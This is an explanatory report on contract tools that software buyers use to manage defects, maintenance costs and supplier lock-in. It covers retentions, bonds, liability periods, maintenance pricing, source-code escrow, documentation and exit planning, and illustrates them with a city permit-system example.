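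### What happened to retentions in construction

Most experience with retentions comes from building work. isurv's *Payment retention* traces the British practice to the 1840s, when many railway contractors went bankrupt and the railway companies began to withhold part of their payments. If a contractor fails, the client can use the withheld money to pay another firm.

The same arrangement exposes the contractor if the client becomes insolvent. The main British evidence is Pye Tait Consulting's *Retentions in the Construction Industry* (2017), a report for the UK government. It estimated that insolvencies had cost the industry nearly £700 million of retention money in three years, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Almost £700m of construction cash retentions lost over three years*. Fenwick Elliott's *Is it time to release retention as we know it?* adds that about 71% of the contractors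 surveyed had experienced delays in getting their retentions back. Some delays were oversights, and some contractors gave up the money to stay on good terms with a client.

The collapse of the construction company Carillion in 2018 made both risks obvious. The law firm Kingsley Napley noted at the time that retentions give a client some security if a contractor fails, but that suppliers are likely to lose the money if the company holding it fails, because it doesn't have to be kept in a separate account. The firm also cited Pye Tait's finding that some contractors raise their prices to cover the cost of retentions.

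These figures all measure harm to contractors. They do not show how many defects contractors repaired because a client was holding their money, which is what a software buyer would most like to know. Money held back is also much safer with a solvent city that contracts directly with its supplier than with a struggling main contractor that owes it to subcontractors.

The UK government has decided that retentions do more harm than good, at least in construction. It proposed a ban in March 2026, after a consultation in which 87% of respondents favoured reform (Wright, 2026, *Government proposes a ban on retentions*). The long title of the UK Parliament's *Commercial Payments Bill [HL]* (2026) limits the ban to the construction sector, so software buyers could keep using retentions.

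BCLP's *Commercial Payments Bill and its impact on construction contracts* (2026) describes a phased ban on retentions, based on the July version of the bill. Firms could still agree new retentions for two years after the rules take effect. New retentions would be banned in the third year, and any remaining retention clauses would no longer apply once that year ended. A client that withheld money after its right to do so had ended would owe the contractor 50% of the sum, or £40 if that was more, on top of the debt and interest.

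The bill is not yet law. *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the bill finished its report stage in the House of Lords on 15 September, with the third reading scheduled for 20 October. BCLP expected it to reach the House of Commons in early 2027 at the earliest and to become law later that year.

### Bonds and milestone payments

With a performance bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay the buyer up to a set amount, often 10% of the price, if the contractor fails to perform. The contractor receives its full price on time and pays a fee for the bond. It normally has to repay whatever the bank or insurer pays out, so while it is solvent it still has a reason to do the work properly.

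A buyer relying on a bond mainly needs to know what it must prove to get paid. Under an on-demand bond, a demand in the right form is enough. According to BCLP, British performance bonds are only available on a "default" basis, which means the client must prove that the contractor broke the contract, and can typically recover money only after the work is complete and the final account settled. A retention bond replaces the cash a client would otherwise hold back, but it can be expensive for small contractors, and an insurer may refuse to cover a weak one. Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* reports doubts among lawyers about whether bonds or letters of credit would protect developers as well as retentions do.

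A default bond is poorly suited to deferred costs in software. If the city could prove that the contractor broke the contract by writing code that was hard to change, it could sue the contractor directly, so the bond would help only if the contractor had no money left.

Milestone payments tie each part of the price to an event. The city might pay 200,000 for an approved design, 300,000 for a first working version, 400,000 on acceptance, and the last 100,000 when the contractor has repaired every defect reported in the first year. The last payment gives the contractor the same incentive as a 10% retention, but its legal position differs because the money is not yet due, so the city is not withholding anything. BCLP suggests milestones as the most obvious substitute for retentions in construction, but warns that a court might treat some of them as unlawful retentions.

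Milestone payments protect the buyer less if the early ones are too large. Suppose the contractor has received 900,000 by the time it delivers the first working version, and finishing the job would cost it 150,000, which is more than the city still owes. The contractor would then lose money by finishing, and the city would have little payment left to withhold.

### Liability periods set by law

If the contract does not set a period, the law usually does. Countries differ most in when it starts, which matters a great deal for hidden defects.

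| Law | Time the buyer has | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, contracts for work | Two years to claim if the work counts as producing or altering a thing, otherwise usually three | Acceptance for the two years; for the three, generally the end of the year in which the buyer learns of the defect |
| Japan, contracts for work since April 2020 | One year to notify the contractor | When the buyer learns of the defect |
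| US Uniform Commercial Code | Four years to sue | Delivery, in most cases |

Suppose the city accepts the permit system on the day of delivery and finds a hidden defect 30 months later. Under the German two-year rule, the city is six months too late, unless the contractor fraudulently concealed the defect. German lawyers disagree about whether software alone counts as a thing, and if it does not, the city is probably still in time. Under the American rule, the city has 18 months left to sue.

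Before the 2020 reform, a Japanese buyer generally had one year from delivery to make a claim, and this buyer would have been 18 months too late. Buyers now have a year from discovering a defect to notify the contractor. The ordinary time limits for legal claims still apply, generally five years from when the buyer knows it can claim and ten years from when the claim arises. Starting the notice period at discovery suits hidden defects best, because the buyer does not lose its rights before it could have known about the defect. The drawback is that the contractor remains open to claims for years.

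These are mostly default rules, and commercial parties can agree to less. The American four-year period is a deadline for suing over a broken promise. If the supplier promised only that the software would work for 30 days, the buyer may have no claim over a failure on day 31. The Code does let a buyer escape a sole remedy that "fails of its essential purpose", for example if the supplier repeatedly tries and fails to repair the software. Courts often apply the Code to packaged software such as Samia's, but they may treat a fully custom system as a service, which other rules govern.

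None of these periods helps much with code that works but is expensive to change, because the city would still have to prove that the code fell below the standard a buyer is entitled to expect.

### New European duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a period that suppliers cannot shorten so easily. Manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU must deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

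The Act's five years of support is close to the 5.3 years the permit system's contractor would need to recover the cost of careful work, but the Act covers only security. If a third of the 15,000 a year went on security repairs, the contractor would save 25,000 over five years, compared with the 80,000 that careful work would cost it. Security updates must also be free, although a manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a product made to order, such as custom software.

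The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. People can claim for injury, damage to their property, or the loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, usually for up to ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale. Manufacturers cannot exclude any of this liability by contract.

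These rules give contractors a strong reason to avoid dangerous defects, but they do little about the deferred costs of a permit system. Only natural persons can claim under them, so the city cannot recover its repair bills this way. A resident whom the system overcharges cannot claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

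## Maintenance clauses and the builder's later income

When the warranty ends, the city must pay for repairs, and the obvious firm to pay is the one that wrote the code. A maintenance agreement sets out what that firm must do and what it may charge. Maintenance can be worth more to the firm than the original job, as it is for the permit system's quick build. Whether a contractor that expects this work wants its code to be easy or hard to change depends on how the city pays for maintenance.

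### What the fee covers

For each kind of maintenance (corrective, adaptive and perfective), the contract has to settle whether the fixed fee covers a job or the supplier can bill for it separately. The Norwegian Government's *Maintenance Agreement* (2024), a standard contract, does roughly the following unless the parties agree otherwise:

| Type of work | Example | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
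| Corrective | Repairing a fee that comes out wrong | Fixed fee |
| Adaptive | Moving to a new version of the software | Fixed fee for the version, hourly rates for installing it and carrying over the customer's own modifications |
| Perfective | Adding a map of current permits | Hourly rates, with a schedule and acceptance criteria for each job |

A new fee rule doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Under the Norwegian agreement, the customer pays for changes required by new laws on its own activities, so the city would probably pay by the hour for someone to look for all forty copies of the old rule.

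Tollen's *General Clauses*, part of a handbook on IT contracts, gives a sample clause requiring the vendor to maintain a system "so that it performs materially in accordance with its Specifications". Warranties usually apply the same test. Tangled code passes if it meets its specification, so the vendor has no duty to tidy it.

For packaged software, the annual maintenance fee is typically 15–20% of the list price, according to Safari Books Online's *Software maintenance support*, an undated book extract. The fee usually covers telephone support, bug fixes and new releases. A buyer that negotiated a 40% discount on the licence would pay 25–33% of the discounted price each year. Custom software has no list price, so the buyer and builder have to agree on the fee.

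Suppliers also limit which versions they support, because repairing the same fault in six old versions is expensive. The *K02 Standard Contract for Long-Term IT Project Appendices*, from the Danish law firm Poul Schmith, leaves a blank for how many versions behind a customer may fall before the service levels stop applying. A customer that refuses a new version containing a repair pays by the hour for any extra work needed to repair the old one. The Norwegian agreement gives the customer slightly more protection, because the customer can usually insist on a different repair if the new version would require changes to its other systems.

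### Deadlines and service credits

Maintenance agreements, like acceptance tests, sort faults by severity, and they set a deadline for each class. The Danish contract classifies a fault by whether it is critical to the customer's work and whether the customer can reasonably work around it. If the two sides disagree, the supplier must use the customer's classification until they resolve the dispute (Poul Schmith, main contract text). Queensland's officials agreed to reclassify major defects as minor, so this power would have helped them only if they had been willing to use it.

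In the Danish contract, the response time ends when the supplier tells the customer that it has started work. A supplier can meet every response deadline and still take three weeks to repair anything, so the city needs a repair deadline as well.

Service credits are deductions from the fee when the supplier misses a target. Suppose the city pays a fixed fee of 100,000 a year. Under the Norwegian Government's default terms, a late repair of a critical or serious error costs the supplier 0.2% of the annual fee, or 200, for each working hour it is late. The penalty is capped at 5% of the annual fee for any one breach and 15% for the year. A single late repair reaches the 5% cap after 25 working hours. If the repair would cost 20,000, a penalty of 5,000 does not by itself make it worth doing. But the customer can also claim compensation for direct losses, and can terminate the agreement once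 penalties reach the yearly limit.

Other credits depend on availability, the share of agreed operating hours in which the system works. If the city's system should run for 160 hours in a month and is down for five, its availability is 155/160, or 96.9%. That is 2.1 percentage points below a target of 99%. The suggested penalty in the Danish template is 10% of the period's fee for each point or part of a point, so the shortfall counts as three points and the supplier would lose 30% of that month's fee, or 2,500.

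These credits reward speed and availability, which are easy to measure. They can even add to technical debt, because the fastest way to meet a repair deadline may be to patch the one screen where the fault appeared rather than fix its cause.

### How tangled code becomes income

To see how payment affects the builder, we can treat the careful build's yearly saving (15,000 on repairs and 45,000 on changes) as the cost of work that is no longer needed. We also assume that the builder's hourly rates cover its costs plus a 20% profit.

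If the city pays by the hour for everything, the builder loses 60,000 of work a year by building carefully, and therefore 12,000 of profit. If a flat fee covers everything, the builder keeps the 60,000 saving. Under the common mixture, a flat fee for repairs and hourly pay for changes, the builder saves 15,000 on repairs but loses 9,000 of profit on changes. The table discounts these amounts at 3.5% over eight years and subtracts the 80,000 that careful work costs.

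| How the city pays for maintenance | Builder's yearly gain from the careful build | Value over eight years | After the extra cost of building carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder gets no maintenance work | 0 | 0 | −80,000 |
| Hourly pay for everything | −12,000 | −82,000 | −162,000 |
| Flat fee for repairs, hourly pay for changes | 6,000 | 41,000 | −39,000 |
| Flat fee for everything | 60,000 | 412,000 | 332,000 |

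Hourly pay roughly doubles the builder's reward for choosing the quick build. To collect it, the builder only has to leave out work that nobody is paying for, without sabotaging anything. The effect is weaker for a firm with a full order book, since its programmers could earn the same profit on another client's system. A firm with a reputation to protect may also forgo the money.

The drawback of the arrangement in the last row is that nobody knows in 2026 what changes the council will want in 2031. A supplier that has promised unlimited changes for a flat fee saves money on each one it delays or declares out of scope, and a city that pays nothing extra for changes will ask for trivial ones. A yearly allowance limits the city's demands, but if the contract counts it in hours, say 500, tangled code uses them up sooner and the builder starts billing again.

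A flat fee also gives the supplier less reason to invest in cutting maintenance costs as the contract nears its end. Suppose merging the forty copies of the fee rule would cost 30,000 and save the supplier 15,000 a year. The supplier should do it if the contract has five years left, but won't if it has only one, even if the city will use the system for another ten years.

Closer supervision might persuade a supplier to do this sort of tidying anyway. Ramasubbu and Kemerer (2021), in *Controlling Technical Debt Remediation in Outsourced Enterprise Systems Maintenance*, used data from 1,824 projects to test whether periodically adjusting the controls on a project helps to remove technical debt. They found that it can, but mainly when someone has already identified a process for moving the system to a new technical platform. On this evidence, a city that only tightens its oversight should not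 expect the supplier to remove much technical debt.

### The price at renewal

A maintenance agreement might last three years, and when it ends, only the builder knows the code. If a rival would have to spend 100,000 studying the code to take over, the builder can add nearly 33,000 a year to its price for the next three years, and do the same at the following renewal. Switching firms does not end the problem, because the new firm would then have the same advantage.

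Economists call this hold-up. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other uses that to demand better terms. Hold-up gives the builder a reason to keep knowledge to itself. If good documentation would cut a rival's study costs from 100,000 to 40,000, writing it reduces the builder's bargaining power by up to 60,000 at each renewal.

The buyer can also exploit the supplier. After the supplier trains five people in the city's permit rules, the city may demand a lower price because those skills are useless elsewhere. A supplier that expects this will train fewer people.

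The best-known study of hold-up in IT outsourcing, *Contractual Provisions to Mitigate Holdup* (Susarla, Subramanyam and Karhade, 2010), examined whether contract terms other than price could reduce it. The sample was 103 US contracts from 1992 to 2005 (HKUST, 2010). Contracts for complex tasks tended to run for less time, since more can go wrong with a long one, but they also tended to include clauses letting the client extend them. Contracts with these clauses were more likely to be renewed, as were very detailed contracts.

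An extension option is meant to encourage a supplier hoping for three more years to invest in the work and behave reasonably over price. It can do this only if the city could plausibly decline to extend. Renewal is an awkward measure of success, because clients that cannot afford to leave renew just as satisfied ones do. Clients may also ask for an extension clause when they already expect to stay. The results therefore fit the theory but don't show that the clauses prevented hold-up, and they come from outsourcing in general, not from firms maintaining code they had written.

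### Agreeing prices before the code exists

The city has the most bargaining power before it chooses a builder, so it should ask for maintenance prices in the original bids. This also deals with the false running costs described earlier. A quick contractor that copied its careful rival's maintenance figure would now lose 60,000 a year.

The Norwegian Government's *Appendices to the Maintenance Agreement* (2024) tell the customer to choose the form of pricing (hourly, unit, fixed or target prices) and to prepare templates for bidders to fill in. Unit prices seem especially useful for changes. The city could ask each bidder to price ten typical changes, such as a new fee rule or an extra field on a form. A builder that keeps the fee rule in one place makes a good profit at that price, while one that has forty copies of the rule in its code may lose money. The list cannot include changes nobody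 has thought of, and the supplier will be tempted to argue that a requested change differs from the one it priced.

Many contracts instead cap the hourly rate or tie it to inflation. Norway's agreement generally allows prices to rise only in line with consumer prices, and it renews automatically. It also makes it hard for the supplier to threaten to leave. A supplier that maintains significant parts of the software cannot give notice during the first four years and must then give 24 months' notice, so the customer is covered for at least six of the permit system's eight years.

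A capped rate doesn't limit the number of hours, however. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*, a theoretical paper whose model includes support after delivery, concludes that time-and-materials contracts suit complex projects when the client can audit the work efficiently. For the fee rule, the auditor would have to judge whether twenty hours was a fair time for the change. Given the state of the code, it may well have been, and the auditor would then approve a bill that better code would have avoided.

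Fixing the price of maintenance in advance can also go wrong if the builder bids too low. The builder may then provide poor service, look for extras to bill or go out of business. If it went out of business, the city would be left with code that no one else understood.

*Optimal Software Outsourcing Contract under Asymmetric Information* (Zeng and Shivendu, 2013) models a client that buys development and maintenance together when some of the software's quality can't be verified. The joint contract helps the client tell efficient developers from inefficient ones. If the parties can verify quality, separate contracts may produce better software and longer support. Buying both from one firm therefore seems most justified for qualities a court can't check, such as how easy the code is to change.

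### A second supplier

The city could avoid paying the builder for tangled code by hiring someone else to do the maintenance. The builder would then not gain the 82,000 it would get under hourly pay, but it would be back in the first row of the table, with no financial reason to spend 80,000 on care.

Splitting the work between two firms might do better. If the builder handled repairs for a flat fee over eight years and another firm made the changes, the careful build would save the builder 15,000 a year without costing it any hourly income. Those savings are worth 103,000, slightly more than the extra care costs. But both firms would edit the same code, and each could blame the other for defects.

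Splitting work between suppliers is easier when the system has separate parts. *Specialization, Integration and Multi-sourcing*, which covers 22,031 large IT outsourcing contracts from 1989 to 2009, found that clients were more likely to use several main vendors on highly modular projects. But a quick build is less likely to be modular, so the buyers who most need a second supplier may have the most trouble using one.

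No published study seems to compare systems maintained by their builder with similar systems maintained by another firm. A fair comparison would be difficult because buyers are more likely to change supplier when they are already unhappy with the code.

Case studies show that the right to hire someone else may not be enough. *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions* (2024) examined a platform for municipal online services whose code other firms could read and change. Municipalities still became tied to the supplier. Some causes were technical, such as design choices that required a particular set of programming tools. Others lay with the municipalities, which disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining the project and sometimes preferred the known risks of technical debt to an uncertain change.

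Buyers can also maintain the system in-house. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that firms which develop their own software with AI depend on AI providers instead of an application's vendor, and that this dependence is easier to escape because several providers offer similar services and the firm keeps its code.

*Continuous Transition in Outsourcing* (2021), a case study of a government payroll service, found that poor records of a system's customisations can make an incoming vendor rely too heavily on the outgoing one. The new vendor then has to learn the system from a firm that has just lost the contract.

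## Escrow, documentation and help with changing supplier

A firm taking over the permit system from its builder would need the source code, the legal right to change it and some way of learning how it works. A city that commissions its own system can ask for a contract that gives it ownership or a broad licence and requires the contractor to deliver the source code with each new version. The city then has the code and the right to change it before anything goes wrong. Many suppliers refuse, especially if they sell much the same code to other customers, and deliver only object code, the version that a computer runs, which programmers find very hard to change. Source code escrow is a compromise in which the supplier deposits the source code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if specified events occur.

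### How escrow works

The customer, the supplier and the escrow agent sign an agreement covering what the supplier must deposit, how the agent will check it and when the customer can have it. Under the standard agreements of NCC, a large British agent, the supplier has 30 days to make its first deposit, according to Pinsent Masons. Source code alone is rarely enough. *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow* also lists documentation, test cases, design models, databases, licences for other firms' components, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into object code).

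A deposit soon goes out of date. If the supplier makes its only deposit in 2027 and fails in 2030, the city gets a system that charges 2027 fees. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) recommends requiring updates at fixed intervals or within a set time of each new release.

The usual events that trigger release from escrow are the supplier's insolvency and a serious failure to maintain the software. Moore & Van Allen's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* suggests adding a failure to repair top-priority faults in time, and a sale of the supplier's business to one of the customer's competitors. Suppliers resist long lists because they fear, with some reason, that a customer will threaten release to win an ordinary argument about support.

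To get the code, the customer sends the agent a written notice, which the agent forwards to the supplier. Escode's *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), a guide from a company that sells escrow, gives the supplier ten business days to respond. If the supplier agrees or doesn't respond, the agent releases the deposit. Releasing it without a response matters because a supplier that has shut down may have nobody left to answer.

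A supplier can also object that the event never happened or that it has since fixed the problem. The agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from a judge or arbitrator, Escode's *IDG research* explains, though customers sometimes expect it to investigate. Escrow therefore works fastest when the supplier has vanished, and much more slowly when the supplier is solvent but provides bad service. This is why SCL's *Investing in business continuity* lists giving the supplier few opportunities to challenge a release as one of the customer's aims.

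Unpaid fees can also delay a release from escrow. VITA's *Software Licensing and Maintenance Contracts*, a manual from Virginia's state IT agency, points out that a bankrupt supplier may stop paying the escrow agent, so the customer may be better off paying the fee itself.

The customer also needs a licence to use what it receives. According to Morgan Lewis, this licence typically lasts as long as the customer's original one. The city may have no programmers of its own, so it should make sure the licence lets another firm edit the code.

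### If an American supplier goes bankrupt

In a US bankruptcy, the trustee who manages the failed firm's affairs can reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. In 1985, a federal appeals court held in *Lubrizol* that a customer whose licence had been rejected could no longer use the technology and could only claim damages. According to Fish & Richardson, such a customer almost never recovers everything it is owed. Congress responded to the ruling in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, as Raymond describes in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*. The 1988 Act's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets and copyright works, so it covers source code (GovInfo).

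Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008) sets out a customer's options when its licence is rejected in bankruptcy. The customer can treat the licence as terminated and claim damages, or keep its rights under the licence and any supplementary agreement, such as an escrow agreement. If it keeps its rights, it must continue paying licence fees, but it cannot make the failed firm maintain the software.

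The contract should therefore price the licence and the maintenance separately. If the city pays a single fee of 100,000 a year for both, it may have to keep paying the full fee to a firm that no longer maintains the software.

Section 365(n) preserves the customer's rights only as they stood just before the supplier's bankruptcy. According to the Senate report that Raymond quotes, the material must also physically exist on the day of the filing. A customer can therefore claim source code that the supplier had already written, but not a manual that the supplier never wrote.

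Many escrow agreements list bankruptcy as a release event, but that condition may not be enforceable. Section 365(e) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally overrides clauses that change a contract solely because one side has gone bankrupt. Raymond, who once worked for an escrow company, thinks Congress probably meant the customer to get the code anyway, but had found no clear ruling by 2007. It is safer to tie release to the trustee's rejection of the licence or to a failure to maintain the software. For example, the agreement could release the code if the supplier leaves a serious fault unrepaired for 30 days, which addresses the customer's concern without mentioning bankruptcy.

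Even then, the customer may need the court's permission to act. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops others from taking the firm's property. In a 1987 case that Raymond discusses, a buyer ended its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier without first asking the court, and had to pay punitive damages.

### Testing the deposit

SCL's *Escrow Agreements* reports that customers often worry that the code will turn out to be incomplete or incomprehensible. An agent can check for missing material in several ways, and each costs more than the one before:

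| Check | What the agent does | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens and catalogues the files and scans them for viruses | Essential files may be missing |
| Building | Compiles the source code into a program | The program may not be the version the customer uses |
| Comparing | Compares the new program with the customer's copy | It may rely on outside services that the agent cannot store |
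| Running | Installs the program on a fresh system and tests it | A new programmer may not understand the code |

Escode's *Deposit Review* describes the first check, which gives a customer an inventory of the deposit. Even if every file is readable, the script that assembles them may be missing.

A rebuild is much better evidence, provided the supplier doesn't help too much. Escode's *Independent Build Verification* asks the supplier to provide a technical contact for remote support if needed, which is reasonable for a first attempt. But if the agent had to call the supplier six times to finish the build, the city could be stuck at the first of those problems once the supplier had failed. The agent should write down each answer, add it to the deposit and then repeat the build without calling. Escode's *Depositing Documentation* describes a related service, in which a consultant watches the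 supplier rebuild the system and records every step.

Nearly all the figures on deposits come from companies that sell escrow. Escode's *Enterprise escrow best practices report* says that more than 76% of deposits sent to Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete and needed more input from the developer before they would compile. (NCC later bought Iron Mountain's escrow business.) The figure is undated, and the seller has an interest in a high number because it also sells the tests. The figure covers only deposits sent for analysis, which may have been better or worse than the rest. Still, the failures are mundane and believable. In *IDG research*, an Iron Mountain executive says that developers often accidentally leave out build instructions and third-party tools.

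How often customers need a release is less clear. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) gives the rarity of releases as one reason to doubt that escrow is necessary. Escode's *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked* (2021) gives a figure of 0.688%, but this refers to disputed releases that went to arbitration, not to the share of escrow agreements that end in a release.

An invented example shows how testing can justify its cost. Suppose the supplier keeps the permit system's source code and has a 4% chance of failing within eight years. If it fails, the city pays a new firm 100,000 to study the code if the deposit is usable, or 1,000,000 for a new system if it isn't. A deposit that is certain to work is therefore worth 4% of the 900,000 saved, or 36,000. If only 24% of deposits work, the value falls to 8,640, which is less than the 16,000 in fees over eight years at 2,000 a year. If another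 10,000 spent on testing raises the chance that the deposit works to 90%, it is worth 32,400 and costs 26,000 in total.

The 24% figure is too pessimistic, because a good programmer can often reconstruct a missing build script. The fee is more realistic, since DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing*, a training course for US defence buyers, gives sample fees of $1,700 to $2,500 for the steps it prices. On these assumptions, untested escrow is poor value and tested escrow is modestly good value. Owning the code and storing a copy is better than either, if the supplier will agree to it.

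### When the code builds but nobody can explain it

Weigl and colleagues, Austrian and German researchers, built a tool to help escrow agents judge whether someone else could maintain a deposited program. The tool rebuilds the program and compares the result with the customer's copy. It also looks for missing licences and calls to outside services, and measures the code and its comments.

They tried it on aTunes, an open-source music player with 81,915 lines of code. The program built successfully, and the result matched the released version apart from some files for other operating systems. Its code was simpler than that in a public collection of projects, with an average complexity of 1.6 per method (a small unit of code) compared with 2.5. The tool also flagged 88 files that seemed to call outside programs or web services. An escrow agent can store a copy of an outside program, but usually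 can't store a copy of another company's web service.

A manual search then found no description of the architecture, meaning the program's main parts and how they fit together. The researchers concluded that this would slow down anyone trying to understand the overall design. The test shows that a deposit can be rebuilt successfully and score well on code measurements while lacking something a new programmer would want at the start. It does not show that maintenance would have been impossible, because nobody outside the project tried to maintain aTunes.

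Software is also a poor way to judge explanations. One of the tool's measures divides a file's complexity by 1 + *C*/100, where *C* is the percentage of lines that are comments. A file with a complexity of 9 and 20% comments scores 9/1.2, or 7.5. Raising the comments to 50% improves the score to 6, even if the new comments are useless.

Customers often get the missing explanations by hiring the failed supplier's former programmers. In *7 Myths about Software Escrow Debunked*, Escode says that more than half of the companies it asked about recent escrow releases had done this. This is good evidence that escrow can work, but it also suggests the deposit alone was often not enough, and a city cannot count on those programmers being available.

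### Documentation that someone else can use

The contract can make documentation a deliverable, with its own acceptance criteria and its own share of the price. "Full documentation" is too vague a requirement, and a minimum number of pages will produce that number of pages. The city should ask for particular documents and test each one:

| Document | What it might explain about the permit system | How to test it |
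|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | Which parts handle fees, plans and card payments | Ask an outside programmer which parts a new payment provider would affect |
| Build instructions | Which compiler, settings and passwords the system needs | Have the outsider install the system on an empty machine |
| Reasons for decisions | Why fees always round down | Pick five odd-looking pieces of code and ask why they are there |
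| Data formats | That status 7 means the applicant withdrew | Load exported records into another program and compare the totals |

Contractors most often leave the reasons for decisions out of the documentation, because the people who made the decisions still remember them. A later programmer can see that the code rounds fees down, but not whether this was a mistake or a condition of a legal settlement. A careful programmer who doesn't know the reason will leave the code alone, and over the years a system can accumulate a lot of code that nobody dares to change. Writing a few sentences at the time of each important decision would prevent this.

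The city can test the documents together by having an outsider make a small change, as in the maintainability trial described earlier. This time the outsider works only from the delivered material and can question the contractor only in writing. Each question shows a gap in the documents, which the contractor must fill before receiving the last payment. A second outsider then makes a different change. If the first outsider asked twelve questions and the second asks two, the documents have improved.

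Hiring two outsiders for three days at 800 a day each would cost the city 4,800. In the earlier example, good documentation cut a rival's study costs from 100,000 to 40,000, so the test would be cheap even if it secured only a small part of that 60,000 reduction.

Documentation requirements are also easier to enforce than most other requirements meant to keep code cheap to change, because a court can establish whether a competent outsider managed to install the system from the instructions. The city should tie enough money to this test that the contractor would lose more by failing it than it would gain from poor documents at renewal. The city should also refuse to accept later changes to the system until the contractor has updated the documents to match.

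### The US military's missing technical data

The US armed forces have often bought weapons without the drawings and repair instructions needed to maintain them, or without the right to share those documents with another firm. In 2006, GAO identified seven Army and Air Force programmes, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the Stryker armoured vehicle, in which missing rights to technical data had limited later choices. The services had planned to do repairs in their own depots, find additional manufacturers or invite competing bids for spare parts, and had to change those plans. For at least three of the programmes, they later tried to get the data, but the manufacturer wouldn't provide it or it would have cost too much.

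GAO found similar trouble with the F-35 fighter in 2023. That March, the aircraft could fly at least one of their assigned missions only about 55% of the time, far below the programme's goals. GAO attributed this partly to maintenance problems, including missing technical data, slow repair depots and inadequate training, but did not isolate the effect of the missing data.

As with maintenance prices, buyers needed to bargain over the data before choosing a manufacturer. In response to the problem, Congress told programme managers in 2006 to assess their long-term data needs and consider a priced option, which lets the buyer order data later at a price agreed at the start.

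A priced option suits engineering drawings, which the manufacturer has to make anyway. It would suit the permit system less well, because if the city waited five years to order an explanation of the contractor's decisions, the people who made them might have left or might have forgotten their reasons.

### Agreeing on the exit at the start

Even when a system is well documented, its maintainers know things that nobody else does, so a new supplier usually wants help from the old one. The old supplier's duty to provide this help is called transition assistance. The new team might spend two weeks watching the old team work, then two weeks doing the work while the old team watches. The second stage is more useful, because people seldom discover what they have misunderstood until they try to do the job.

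A supplier that has lost the contract has better uses for its best staff than helping its replacement, so the two sides need to agree on a price for that help in advance. Suppose the help would cost the supplier 20,000 and would cut the new firm's study costs from 100,000 to 50,000. Without an agreed price, the supplier can ask for nearly 50,000, leaving the city hardly better off than with no help. If the original contract fixes the price at 25,000, switching costs the city 75,000 instead of 100,000. Because switching costs less, the old supplier has less room to raise its price at renewal, so the clause can save the city up to 25,000 even if it never switches. A fixed price tempts the supplier to send whoever is least busy, so the contract should name the roles it must supply and make part of the fee depend on the new team completing some agreed tasks by itself.

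The UK government's Model Services Contract, a template for complex services contracts worth more than £20 million, includes a schedule on exit. The supplier must deliver an exit plan within three months of the contract taking effect, and keep it up to date. The plan includes a timetable and explains how services, data and systems will be transferred, what help the supplier will provide and what it will charge. It must deal separately with an ordinary exit and an emergency one, in which the supplier may be unable to give full help. The supplier must also keep registers of its assets and subcontracts, and supply the information rival bidders need when the government puts the work out to tender again.

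The plan is worth asking for this early, even though much of it will change before anyone uses it, because a supplier in its third month still wants to please the customer. Writing it may also reveal problems, such as a vital component licensed only to the supplier, while they are still fairly cheap to fix.

### Exit plans for banks

Most buyers can choose whether to plan an exit, but since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. The firms must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house, test the plans sufficiently and review them periodically. The contract must provide a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running.

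DORA also requires technology service contracts to provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the provider becomes insolvent, closes or loses the contract. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to prepare for a "stressed exit", such as after a provider fails, as well as a planned one.

Testing is the most valuable of these requirements, and probably the easiest to meet with a token effort. A bank could hold a meeting at which managers talk through the plan, or it could restore last night's data on another provider's machines and process a day's payments. Running the system this way would reveal far more than a meeting, but it is expensive, and DORA lets firms scale the effort to their size and risks. A city is not subject to these rules, but it could do the less expensive part and restore its permit records somewhere else once a year.

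### When the supplier also runs the system

Escrow developed for software that customers ran on their own machines. If the supplier failed, the customer's copy kept working, and the customer had time to obtain the source code and find someone to maintain it. With a hosted service, the supplier runs the software and often holds the only up-to-date copy of the data. If the supplier stops paying for its servers, the service may end the same day, which makes ten business days a long time to wait for an escrow release.

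Silicon Practice, a British company that built and hosted websites for doctors' surgeries, went into administration (a form of insolvency) in October 2026. *If your web supplier went bust tonight, what would you still own?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that hundreds of surgeries lost their websites and online consultation forms with little or no warning. NHS England said fewer than 10% of the more than 6,000 surgeries in England were affected. *Hundreds of NHS GP Websites Go Offline* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports warnings that surgeries might not have received some patients' requests.

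An emergency effort restored the websites of thirty GP surgeries serving 200,000 patients after their supplier, Silicon Practice, collapsed (Hollinshead, 2026, *Emergency operation restores GP websites after Silicon Practice collapse*). Some patient information was still only in the supplier's system, and NHS England's chief technology officer asked the surgeries to preserve it. It is unclear whether any surgery had an escrow agreement. Source code released from escrow would not by itself have recovered the patients' requests or given a surgery control of a web address registered in the supplier's name.

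Escrow for a hosted service has to cover the running environment as well as the code. Escode's *Testing and Verification* describes one check that confirms the login details for the supplier's cloud accounts work, and another that rebuilds the whole environment on separate infrastructure. Login details allow the fastest recovery, but they are useless if the cloud company has already closed the account over unpaid bills. A separate copy of the environment avoids that risk but costs more to maintain.

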